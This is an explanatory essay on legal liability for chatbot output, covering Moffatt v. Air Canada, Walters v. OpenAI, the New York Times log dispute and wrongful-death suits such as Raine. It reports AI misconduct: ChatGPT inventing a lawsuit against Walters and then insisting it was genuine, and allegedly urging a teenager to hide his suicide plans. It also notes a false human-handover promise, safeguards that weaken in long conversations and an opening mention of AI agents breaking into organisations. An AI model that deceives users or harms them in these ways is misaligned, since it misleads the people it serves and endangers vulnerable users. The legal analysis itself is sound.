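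That protection has limits. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), California's Supreme Court refused to apply section 1151 to strict liability claims over defective products. Courts can also admit evidence of repairs for other purposes, and if OpenAI wants to persuade a judge that no injunction is necessary, it will have to describe the repairs itself. Federal appeals courts have mostly held that the federal rule covers a repair but not the investigation that led to it. OpenAI has said that its new monitoring would have caught the agents in time. LASST could present that statement as a finding about cause, and OpenAI could present it as a description of a repair.

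Publishing an incident report still makes it easier to sue the company. Claimants need to know enough to make a plausible complaint before they can demand internal records, and OpenAI's report gave LASST the dates and decisions without such a demand. But silence would probably not have hidden OpenAI's role for long, because Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion and its investigators had found the address of an OpenAI server in their evidence. A company is more tempted to stay silent when the victim has not noticed the intrusion, as with two of the organisations that Claude broke into, unless a law requires a report.

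Under US aviation law, claimants in a suit for damages cannot use the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence, although they can use the facts its investigators collected. A similar rule for AI incidents would let investigators write freely about causes without hiding the alert of 27 June from a court. But the Board can demand evidence, and it writes its own reports. If lawmakers gave the same protection to reports that companies write about themselves, claimants could no longer use the companies' admissions as evidence and still wouldn't have an independent account.

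## Court disputes over what a chatbot said: Air Canada, Walters and The New York Times

The nonprofit that sued OpenAI could draw on the company's own detailed report, but most people who complain about a chatbot start with a screenshot. In a small claim against Air Canada, a screenshot was enough to win, and nobody asked why the chatbot had made its mistake. A radio host who sued OpenAI had a complete record of the conversation and still lost. The New York Times and OpenAI have fought for more than two years over access to millions of conversations.

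### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver and asked its chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved relatives. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for a refund. Air Canada refused, because its policy did not allow claims after travel.

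Rivers decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which can accept evidence that a court would exclude. Moffatt had kept a screenshot of the chatbot's answer and emailed it to the airline. An Air Canada representative wrote back that the chatbot had used "misleading words". After that admission, the tribunal didn't need a log to establish what the chatbot had told Moffatt.

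Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The phrase "separate legal entity" is his, though people often attribute it to the airline. He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the company was responsible for everything on it.

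To succeed in a claim of *negligent misrepresentation*, Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care and carelessly made a wrong or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. Only the question of carelessness could have required examining the software. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. The airline had argued that the chatbot's answer linked to a page with the correct rule, but it did not explain why customers should trust one part of its website more than another.

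Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used. The conversation took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so the chatbot may not have been a language model. The result would have been the same whether the wrong answer came from an outdated script or was made up by a model.

The tribunal's finding against Air Canada was reasonable on the evidence, since the airline could have compared the chatbot's answers with its own published policy. But one wrong answer doesn't prove carelessness. If Air Canada had shown that it tested the chatbot on thousands of questions and corrected the errors it found, the tribunal would have had to consider how often such mistakes still happened, and perhaps why.

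Moffatt also had to prove the human half of the but-for test, which is that the customer would have acted differently without the chatbot's answer. Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full price, because Moffatt had asked about the reduced fares beforehand and pursued the refund persistently afterwards. The airline offered no evidence of what the reduced fare would have been, so Rivers drew an *adverse inference*, meaning he assumed the evidence would not have helped the airline, and used Moffatt's figure. He awarded $812.02, including interest and fees.

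### Walters v. OpenAI: what happened in the session

On 3 May 2023, the Second Amendment Foundation (SAF), a gun rights group, sued the attorney general of Washington state. Frederick Riehl, a journalist who sat on SAF's board, asked ChatGPT to summarise the complaint. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) uses the logs and Riehl's testimony to reconstruct what happened next. It is one side's account, but it cites the log entry for each message.

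1. Riehl pasted sections of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary.
2. He started a new session and gave ChatGPT only a link to the complaint. It replied that it had no internet access and could not read documents.
3. He entered the link again. This time ChatGPT apologised, wrote that it had reviewed the document, and described a lawsuit about embezzlement by an unnamed SAF treasurer.
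4. He asked whether it could read the link. It answered yes and named the defendant as Mark Walters, a radio host and a friend of Riehl's.
5. He asked for the paragraph about Walters, and ChatGPT invented one.
6. He asked for news reports about the case. ChatGPT replied that its knowledge ended in September 2021.
7. Riehl called the head of SAF, who told him the story was made up. When Riehl challenged ChatGPT, it answered that the document appeared to be a genuine complaint against Walters.

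Riehl knew within about 90 minutes that the accusation was false, and he never published it. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation the next month.

In the log, ChatGPT summarised the complaint correctly when it had the text and invented one when it had only the link, so the missing text probably contributed to the error. With only one session of each kind, this is weak evidence, and it doesn't explain why ChatGPT accused Walters in particular.

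Riehl and Walters re-entered the same messages the next day, and the error did not recur. OpenAI argued from this that the mistake was momentary. But two attempts could easily miss even a fairly common error. They also weren't true replays, because once ChatGPT's first answer differed, Riehl's later messages no longer fit the conversation. The log had already shown that ChatGPT produced the words.

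### Why Walters lost

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, without a trial, on three separate grounds.

The first concerned the meaning of ChatGPT's answer. In Georgia, a statement is defamatory only if a reader could reasonably take it as describing actual facts about the claimant. Cason decided that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the answer that way. According to Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era*, she stressed that ChatGPT had warned Riehl it could not open the document, that OpenAI's terms warned of inaccurate output, that Riehl had the real complaint, and that he quickly recognised the answer as invented.

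However, Riehl testified that at one point he suspected ChatGPT had found another, non-public lawsuit against Walters. OpenAI acknowledged this testimony in a footnote to its brief, but replied that no reasonable user would have thought so.

The second ground was fault. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, by the law professor Eric Goldman, quotes the order at length. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would sometimes invent facts. Cason answered that this argument would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful the company had been. Walters had offered no evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. As a public figure, he also had to prove *actual malice*, meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. OpenAI's expert testified that the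 company had gone to great lengths to reduce such errors, and Walters did not try to rebut that testimony.

The third ground was that Walters, by his own admission, had suffered no damage. He also could not recover punitive damages, because he had never asked OpenAI for a correction.

Cason treated the warnings both as a reason not to read the answer as fact and as evidence of care. The evidence on error reduction counted mainly because nobody contested it, and it was about ChatGPT in general. Cason did not need to know why ChatGPT had produced this accusation. Walters could have used the log more, since it shows that ChatGPT refused correctly the first time it received the link. An expert could have tested how often ChatGPT invented a document instead of refusing, and whether OpenAI could have made refusals more consistent at a reasonable cost.

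Goldman points out that if disclaimers can defeat a claim, suits over invented facts are unlikely to succeed. He also notes that measuring care by industry practice favours OpenAI, which largely sets that practice. A disclaimer should count for less when the reader can't check the output. Riehl could check it against the real complaint, but an employer who asks a chatbot about a job applicant may never learn that an accusation was false.

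Tedone (2026), in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*, adds that under English law a claimant must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to their reputation. Every reader of a newspaper gets the same article, but a chatbot may give each user a different answer, so it is hard to establish how many people saw the accusation. To find out, a claimant would need the company to search its logs for the claimant's name.

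### Later defamation suits

Two other American suits ended without a ruling on whether the output was defamatory. Jeffery Battle sued Microsoft in 2023 because its Bing search engine had mixed him up with a man convicted in a terrorism case, and a federal judge sent the dispute to arbitration in 2024. The activist Robby Starbuck sued Meta in April 2025 after its chatbot falsely linked him to the attack on the US Capitol, and Meta settled that August.

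Starbuck then sued Google in Delaware in October 2025 over what the law firm Benesch describes as false accusations of sexual assault and criminal records. In Minnesota, the solar company Wolf River Electric sued Google over an AI summary stating that the state's attorney general was suing Wolf River.

These claimants have tried to avoid the weaknesses in Walters's case. Starbuck said Meta had known about the false statements for months, which bears on fault, and Wolf River says it lost customers, which would count as damage. If a company keeps producing a false statement after a complaint, the claimant can argue about the company's response and needs to know less about why the model first made the error.

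### The New York Times: copying and contrived prompts

The Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement on 27 December 2023. It attached to its complaint examples of ChatGPT's underlying model reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI replied that such copying was a rare bug and that the newspaper had manipulated the prompts, often by pasting in long excerpts.

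Both can be right, because a model trained many times on the same article may give each next word a very high probability once the prompt contains the opening paragraphs. If the prompt makes each correct token of a 100-token passage 99% likely, the model reproduces the whole passage in about 37% of attempts. If an ordinary question makes each correct token 90% likely, the model reproduces the passage about once in 38,000 attempts. Someone who tries many articles and keeps the best results can fill an exhibit with copies that ordinary users would almost never see.

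The contrived prompts are still good evidence for part of the Times's case. If a prompt contains the first three paragraphs of an article and the model reproduces the fourth verbatim without searching the web, the fourth almost certainly came from its training data. But the exhibit can't show how often copying happens in ordinary use. Measuring that would require a random sample of real conversations, including those in which ChatGPT searched the web and those that users later deleted.

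### The fight over the logs

OpenAI was deleting some of those conversations. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise delete. Three days later, she refused OpenAI's request to reconsider (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*, 2025). The next week, OpenAI (2025) objected that users own their conversations and rely on being able to delete them. The duty to keep new conversations ended that September.

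The publishers had asked for 120 million conversations. OpenAI offered 20 million, citing the cost of processing more, and the publishers accepted this as a first step. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) reports that OpenAI drew the sample at random from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and education customers and companies that use the models through the API.

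OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the relevant conversations. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law* (2025) relies on an estimate from the publishers' side that 200 to 1,200 conversations, or 0.001% to 0.006% of the sample, might support their claim. The company argued that disclosing the rest would needlessly invade users' privacy. The News Plaintiffs (2025), as the suing publishers call themselves, dismissed the privacy concern as "simply a pretext".

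Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample with identifying details removed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI ordered to turn over 20 million ChatGPT chats*, she considered the logs relevant partly because OpenAI had accused the Times of manipulating evidence. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that District Judge Sidney Stein upheld her orders in January 2026.

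The privacy objection had some merit, because what people write often identifies them even after software removes their names. But OpenAI's proposal would have made the publishers rely on OpenAI's own search. The accuracy of a count of copies depends on how the copies are found, so a party that disputes the count has to be able to run its own search.

OpenAI produced the sample in December with more than 19 billion redactions, roughly a thousand per conversation, and Wang called the result "unusable". OpenAI produced a less redacted version on 22 January 2026, a week before the deadline for gathering evidence. In March, Wang ordered the company to produce 88 million more logs, dating from before it installed a filter against copying, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

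### What the counts show

In September 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft asked the court to rule for them without a trial. They argue that training on the articles is *fair use*, a US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, depending partly on the purpose of the copying and its effect on the market for the original. The ChatGPT figures below come from OpenAI's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026). The Copilot figure comes from Microsoft's filing, as reported in Abu-Fadel's *Microsoft says Copilot chat logs undercut New York Times copyright claims* (2026).

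| Who tested | What they examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's expert | 20 million sampled ChatGPT conversations | 24 verbatim copies, or 1.2 per million |
| Publishers' experts | ChatGPT logs, in several analyses | 0.02 to 1.1 copies per million |
| Publishers' expert | 8.2 million Copilot conversations that mentioned the publishers' websites | 59,545 that shared at least 16 words with news content Copilot had drawn on, or about 7,300 per million |
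| OpenAI's expert | More than 68,000 answers to prompts about 710 randomly chosen works | No copies |
| Publishers' experts | More than 250 million prompts meant to force copying, some to non-public models | Parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works |

The Copilot rate is about 6,000 times OpenAI's figure for ChatGPT. It is higher because Microsoft's logs were more likely to involve news, 16 shared words is a low threshold, and Copilot had looked up the articles instead of recalling them from training. Neither rate is wrong, but a judge has to know what each expert counted, and in which conversations, before comparing the rates.

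Sampling error is a minor problem for OpenAI's figure. With 24 copies in 20 million conversations, the true rate in the population sampled is probably between 0.8 and 1.8 per million. At the observed rate of 1.2 per million, ten billion conversations would contain about 12,000 copies.

Finding no copies of the 710 works adds little evidence. Even if copies of articles appeared in users' conversations at a rate of 1.2 per million, a test of 68,000 answers would have a 92% chance of finding none. Prompts about the articles should be more likely to produce copies than ordinary conversation, but the test can't rule out a rate of a few per hundred thousand.

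### Was the sample fair?

In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to penalise OpenAI. They allege that it deleted billions of conversations after the Times sued, some of them after Wang's order, and replaced about a tenth of the sample because of deletions and a "processing error". They say the replacements left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up articles online. They also allege that OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs, although it already had tools to do so and a set of 78 million conversations stripped of personal details. OpenAI had said that this set came from the same pool of conversations as the sample and so was not a new source.

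The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete logs would have shown "substantial and systematic" copying. Under the federal rules, a judge can order measures to cure the harm from lost electronic evidence, but can presume the evidence was unfavourable only if the party that lost it intended to keep it from the other side. Rivers could draw his adverse inference against Air Canada without finding that intent, because the airline had failed to offer evidence.

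If the missing tenth of the sample had contained copies at ten times the rate of the rest, the overall rate would be 1.9 times as high, but still very low. The replacements alone therefore couldn't have made common copying look rare unless the missing conversations were extremely unusual. The deletions before the sampling are harder to assess. People who used ChatGPT to get around a paywall may have been more likely to delete the conversation, and nobody can calculate from the surviving logs how many did.

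The court dismissed some claims by the Times and the publisher Ziff Davis on 6 August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*. On 2 November, the publishers were still waiting for a ruling on fair use, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). The rate of copying is only part of the fair use question, because the publishers also object to the use of their articles in training and to products that compete with them.

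### Screenshots, session records and samples as evidence

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot (*Moffatt*) | The words one user saw | The earlier conversation, the model version, and whether anyone altered the image |
| Session record (*Walters*) | The whole exchange, including warnings and refusals | What other users saw, and what this user did away from the screen |
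| Large sample of logs (*New York Times*) | How often a kind of output occurs in ordinary use | What deleted conversations contained, and whether a particular user received the output |

None of the three establishes why the model produced the words.

Anyone can edit a web page's text in a browser and take a screenshot, so a screenshot is weak evidence if the company disputes it. In a US court, the person who took it can usually get it admitted by testifying that it is accurate, but the judge or jury still has to decide whether to believe them. A matching entry in the company's log would largely settle whether the chatbot produced the text, if the log still exists.

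The pharmacy's customer should therefore send her screenshot to the pharmacy immediately and ask it to confirm the reply in writing and keep the log. A written admission like Air Canada's would still be available after the developer deleted its copy of the log.

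## Proving that a chatbot contributed to a death: Raine v. OpenAI and related suits

Moffatt could explain to the tribunal why the chatbot's answer had mattered, but when the user has died, a court has to work this out from the chat logs and from what other people saw. The relatives must prove that the company's choices led to the harmful replies and that the replies contributed to the death. Engineers can test only the first claim by experiment, by running the model again.

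### What Adam Raine's parents allege

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old student in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025. He had started using ChatGPT the previous September, mainly for schoolwork. His parents sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco in August 2025.

The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, makes seven claims. Two are for *strict product liability*, which doesn't require proof of carelessness. They allege that ChatGPT's design was defective and that OpenAI failed to warn of the danger. Two more make the same allegations under negligence law. The other three are an unfair business practices claim, a *wrongful death* claim for the parents' own loss, and a *survival action* for claims Adam could have brought had he lived.

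The complaint's account of the conversations is allegation, and the plaintiffs' lawyers chose which passages to quote. They allege that ChatGPT became Adam's closest confidant, gave him information about methods of suicide and offered to draft a note. They also allege that when he wrote that he wanted someone to find a sign of his plans and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden. The last allegation matters most for causation because, although he could have found the information elsewhere, a reply that talked him out of alerting his family may have removed a chance of rescue.

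The complaint also cites OpenAI's automatic monitoring, which allegedly flagged 377 messages for self-harm content, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%, according to Tech Policy Press. Yet the last image Adam uploaded allegedly scored 0% for self-harm risk, Courthouse News reports. If both allegations are true, OpenAI had two separate faults to repair. Its system flagged many messages without triggering an effective response, and it failed to detect the danger in a critical image.

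The flags are better evidence of what OpenAI could have known than of what caused the death. A score of 90% is the software's confidence that a message belongs in a category and doesn't measure the user's risk of dying. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. That figure is even weaker evidence, because a reply that gives a suicide hotline number could count as a mention.

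The complaint alleges that OpenAI twice changed its written rules on how its models handle self-harm. On 8 May 2024, OpenAI allegedly replaced a rule to refuse discussion of self-harm with one to stay in the conversation and let users feel heard, while not encouraging self-harm. On 12 February 2025, it allegedly took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and asked the model to take extra care instead. The complaint also alleges that Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 in April, and that his messages containing self-harm language increased tenfold.

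### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered on 25 November 2025 that the death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot about recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025) reports that he also told ChatGPT he repeatedly reached out to people he trusted. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the original complaint quoted the chats selectively, and that the company had given the court the transcripts under seal.

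The two sides' numbers are compatible, since a system can flag 377 messages and also recommend help more than 100 times. A jury would need the whole record in order, with times, because a hundred good replies over seven months would not cancel out a harmful one in the final hours, and a few terrible replies don't show what the thousands of others were like.

OpenAI also blamed misuse. Its policies "prohibit the use of ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm", as quoted in PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*. This defense is the weakest part of OpenAI's answer because, under California product law, makers are generally responsible for misuse they could reasonably foresee, and a company that prohibits a particular use has evidently foreseen it.

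The argument that Adam was already at risk is much more serious. If his suicidal thoughts began years before he used ChatGPT, it can't have started them. It could still have made them worse, or caused him to die in a crisis he would otherwise have survived.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post, *Helping people when they need it most*. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes the company's plans to block content better and make emergency services easier to reach. The post is also useful to claimants because OpenAI admitted in it that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training may degrade.

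A plausible reason is that after hundreds of turns, the model's input includes many of its own accommodating replies, and its next reply tends to continue the pattern. Anthropic suspects a similar momentum effect in Mythos 5.

Long conversations are also riskier because each reply is another chance for a safeguard to fail. If a safeguard works in 99% of replies and never weakens, it will still fail about three times in 300 replies, and the chance of at least one failure is 95%. If it weakens and works in only 95% of replies, it will fail about 15 times.

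Investigators could separate these two effects by replaying a critical message from the log to the same version of the model. They would test the message alone, with the few turns before it, and with the full conversation before it, repeating each test many times. If harmful replies became more common with more history, the safeguard had weakened. They would need the system prompt, the facts about Adam that ChatGPT had stored in its memory, and a copy of that model version, which OpenAI has since replaced.

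Engineers could test the February 2025 change the same way. Adam's heavier use afterwards fits the family's account, but a teenager whose condition was getting worse might have written more about it under any rules. The date of a change to a written rule also doesn't show when the model's behaviour changed, because OpenAI has to train the model to follow the rule. If engineers ran his January messages on the later version and his March messages on the earlier one, they could distinguish a change in the model from a change in Adam. His logs can't provide a similar comparison for the May 2024 rule, because OpenAI introduced it before he began using ChatGPT.

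Even a clear result would leave open which safer design ChatGPT should be compared with. The complaint treats outright refusal as the safer design, but a refusal may make a person in crisis feel rejected. A model could instead continue the conversation, decline to help with any plan, and bring in a human. The family's case is stronger if it compares ChatGPT with that design.

In a related suit, the parents of Zane Shamblin, who died at 23, allege that ChatGPT displayed a message about handing the conversation to a human when no handover took place, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Investigators can check this without a statistical test by finding out whether the software could transfer a conversation. A false promise of help can also lead to harm, because someone who thinks a person is coming has less reason to call anyone else.

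### From the replies to the death

California juries decide causation by asking whether the defendant's conduct, or the product's defect, was a *substantial factor* in the harm. The state's Supreme Court preferred this wording in *Mitchell v. Gonzales* (1991), partly because jurors misunderstood the older term "proximate cause". A substantial factor must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only or main cause.

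The test usually requires but-for cause, although it sounds looser. The exception is where two causes were each enough on their own to produce the harm. The Raines therefore have to show that Adam would probably not have died when he did without the defect. They don't have to show that ChatGPT caused his suicidal thoughts, and his vulnerability is not in itself a defence. Courthouse News reports that their lawyer, Jay Edelson, has promised to prove that Adam "would be alive today" if not for the decisions of OpenAI and Altman.

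Relative risks help with a faulty server but are of little use here, because nobody has published suicide rates for otherwise similar users with and without a given safeguard. People in distress may also turn to chatbots more often, so a higher suicide rate among heavy users would not show that the chatbot was responsible. The evidence has to come from the individual case: whether the person who died had hesitated, what they did after particular replies, whether they had made earlier attempts, and what their family and friends noticed.

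Even if each of the two links is more likely than not, the chance that both hold may be below 50%. Suppose a jury thinks it 80% likely that the design caused the harmful replies, and 60% likely that Adam would have lived without those replies. If the two are independent, the chance that both are true is 48%. Jurors rarely multiply probabilities themselves, but an expert for the defence might present this calculation.

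*Suicide as an intervening act*

Courts traditionally treated suicide as a free choice that broke the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court kept part of that rule for negligence. A negligent defendant could be liable if the negligence caused an uncontrollable impulse to commit suicide, but not if the person understood the act and could have refrained. A defendant who meant to cause serious mental distress could be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the suicide.

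Hospitals and jails are an exception because they have a duty to protect people in their care from suicide. In *Nally v. Grace Community Church* (1988), California's Supreme Court refused to extend such a duty to church counsellors. OpenAI can argue that a chatbot resembles a hospital even less than a church counsellor does. The families can reply that they are accusing OpenAI of selling something that made matters worse, not of failing to rescue a stranger.

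The families' reply seems right where the company built a safeguard against suicide and the safeguard failed. It is odd to excuse that failure by calling the suicide unexpected when the safeguard was meant to prevent suicide. Their reply is weaker where the user never mentioned suicide.

A criminal case suggests that words alone can cause a death. In 2019, Massachusetts's highest court upheld the involuntary manslaughter conviction of Michelle Carter, who at 17 had pressed her boyfriend by phone to go through with suicide when he hesitated. The trial judge relied more on that pressure than on her earlier encouragement. It would likewise help a civil claimant to identify the replies the chatbot gave while the user was undecided.

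*Foreseeability*

The flags, test results and employees' warnings matter mainly as evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) discusses internal safety records as evidence of foreseeability. OpenAI published its admission about long conversations four months after Adam died, so his parents need documents showing that staff knew of the weakness before he died.

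| Question | Finding that helps the family | Finding that helps OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Did the design cause the replies? | Harmful replies become much more common with the full conversation or the later model | The rate is the same with either version and any length |
| Were the replies a but-for cause and a substantial factor? | The log shows hesitation, then replies that discouraged him from seeking help | Evidence of a settled plan that the replies didn't affect |
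| Did the suicide break the chain? | The replies worsened his condition or reduced his control | Evidence of a deliberate decision with other causes |
| Was the harm foreseeable? | Flags, and internal tests dated before the death | No warning signs, and a weakness nobody had yet found |

### Garcia: a ruling on products, then a settlement

The first important ruling came in a suit against Character Technologies, the maker of Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on the service. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its two founders and Google.

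In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as how it checked ages, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Tech Justice Law, which represents Garcia, says Conway also ruled that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google significantly helped Character.AI while knowing of the dangers, and that she kept the founders in the case because they were personally involved.

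At that stage, a judge assumes that the claimant's allegations are true and asks whether they would add up to a valid claim. Conway therefore did not decide why Sewell died. In January 2026, the parties and families in several other states agreed to settle. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because a trial would be expensive and embarrassing, so the agreement isn't evidence of what caused his death. The settlement also meant that no jury would hear experts argue about the logs.

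Character Technologies went bankrupt later in 2026. A US bankruptcy automatically pauses lawsuits against the company. Unless insurance covers their claims, injured people normally have to share what is left after secured lenders have taken their part, and so would a family still owed settlement money. The pause doesn't usually protect other defendants, so claimants who haven't settled have more reason to pursue Google. If the company sells its service, they should also ask the court to make the buyer keep the logs.

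### Product or service?

A San Francisco judge put *Raine* and 11 other suits against OpenAI under joint management in February 2026. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that the cases were paused until a trial judge took over. The lawyers' motion described eight of the suits, and the five people who died in those cases were aged 16 to 48, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

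By 1 December, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) describes a basic dispute in these suits over OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service, which would exempt it from strict product liability.

National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) explains that courts in California have disagreed about whether product liability law applies to social media. In Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Social Media Cases* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl rejected product liability claims but let a negligence claim continue. A month later, a federal judge in Oakland looked at each design feature separately and allowed some product claims. The federal judge's approach suits chatbots better, because a memory feature or a false handover message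 can be defective whether or not the chatbot as a whole counts as a product. If OpenAI persuades the court that product liability law doesn't apply, the families can still claim negligence, but they will have to prove carelessness as well as causation, which both kinds of claim require.

### Free speech and platform immunity

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment's protection of speech barred Garcia's claims. Conway wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech, though she let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech.

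Older cases favour the companies more. In *McCollum v. CBS* (1988), a California appeals court threw out a suit by parents who blamed a song for their son's suicide, holding that the First Amendment protected the song and that the death was not a foreseeable result. But a chatbot, unlike a recorded song, responds to what one person has just disclosed. That makes its replies more like Carter's phone calls, and the Massachusetts court also rejected her free speech defence. Courts could reasonably protect general discussion of suicide while allowing claims over replies that encourage a particular user.

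OpenAI also raised Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act as a defence against the Raines, according to *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT*. The section stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, so it protects a social network when a user posts something harmful. It fits a chatbot badly because the model composes the reply, and the law's two main sponsors have said that it doesn't cover generative AI.

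Section 230 may not bar claims about a product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let parents sue over a feature that displayed a user's speed, because they were suing Snap as a designer and not as a publisher. The *Garcia* ruling doesn't settle whether Section 230 bars such claims, because Character Technologies didn't rely on it when asking for dismissal.

### Suits over violence against others

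In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut. Fortune (2025) reports that her estate sued OpenAI and Microsoft, alleging that ChatGPT had intensified his paranoid delusions and directed them at her. Soelberg's estate sued separately in federal court. In April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit while her estate's state case went ahead, because he doubted that case would resolve everything, according to Daily Journal (2026). Much the same chat history would be evidence in both suits, but two juries could reach different answers without contradicting each other, because one would decide whether ChatGPT contributed to a killing and the other whether it contributed to a suicide.

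When a user harms somebody else, the company can argue that it had no duty to protect the victim and that the user's crime broke the chain of causation. American law generally imposes no duty to control another person, or to warn others about them, without a special relationship. California made an exception in *Tarasoff v. Regents* (1976), which requires therapists to protect an identifiable person whom a patient threatens. ChatGPT is not a licensed therapist, so claimants would have to persuade a court to extend the exception or argue that OpenAI itself created the danger.

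The outcome of some of these suits could depend on whether automatic flags alerted OpenAI to what a user intended. A widow whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI replies that it could not have known what the gunman intended, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

That reply would be harder to make about the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. According to Michigan Public (2026), seven suits allege that OpenAI failed to report the attacker, although it had flagged her account for "gun violence activity and planning". To prove causation, the families would also have to show that the police would have acted on a report and prevented the attack, which would depend on what the report would have contained and what the police already knew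 about her.

A court can sometimes act before anyone proves what caused the harm. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep blocking the account of a man who had allegedly used ChatGPT to harass his former girlfriend, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order was temporary and left liability to be decided later.

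State governments may also avoid the hardest causal question. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases on 14 October 2026. Under consumer protection laws, a state can usually seek penalties for misleading the public without proving that the practice caused a particular death.

### Do the repairs work?

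OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025. Parents who link their account to a teenager's can set quiet hours, turn off memory and get an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. In January 2026, the company began estimating users' ages from how they use ChatGPT so it could apply stricter settings to likely minors. It also began sending some sensitive conversations to models that reason before they answer. Character.AI went further and barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

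The main published measurements are OpenAI's own, from October 2025. In more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, an updated GPT-5 behaved as the company wanted 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. OpenAI estimated that its latest models were more than 95% reliable on a new set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them.

These results suggest that the weakness that matters most in *Raine* has really been reduced. But OpenAI wrote the tests, defined the desired behaviour and used software to grade the 1,000 conversations. The clinicians it consulted agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time about which replies were acceptable. Even a small failure rate could also affect many people. OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs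 of possible suicidal planning or intent.

A chatbot could do perfectly on a test made up of single questions and still fail after a month of conversation with the same person. In one such test, Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, which regularly refused to answer the six riskiest but responded less consistently to slightly more indirect ones, according to Fortune (2025). Deaths are too rare, and have too many other causes, to show quickly whether a repair works. OpenAI could instead introduce a change to randomly chosen groups of users at different times, and have outside clinicians compare samples of flagged conversations without knowing which group they came from.

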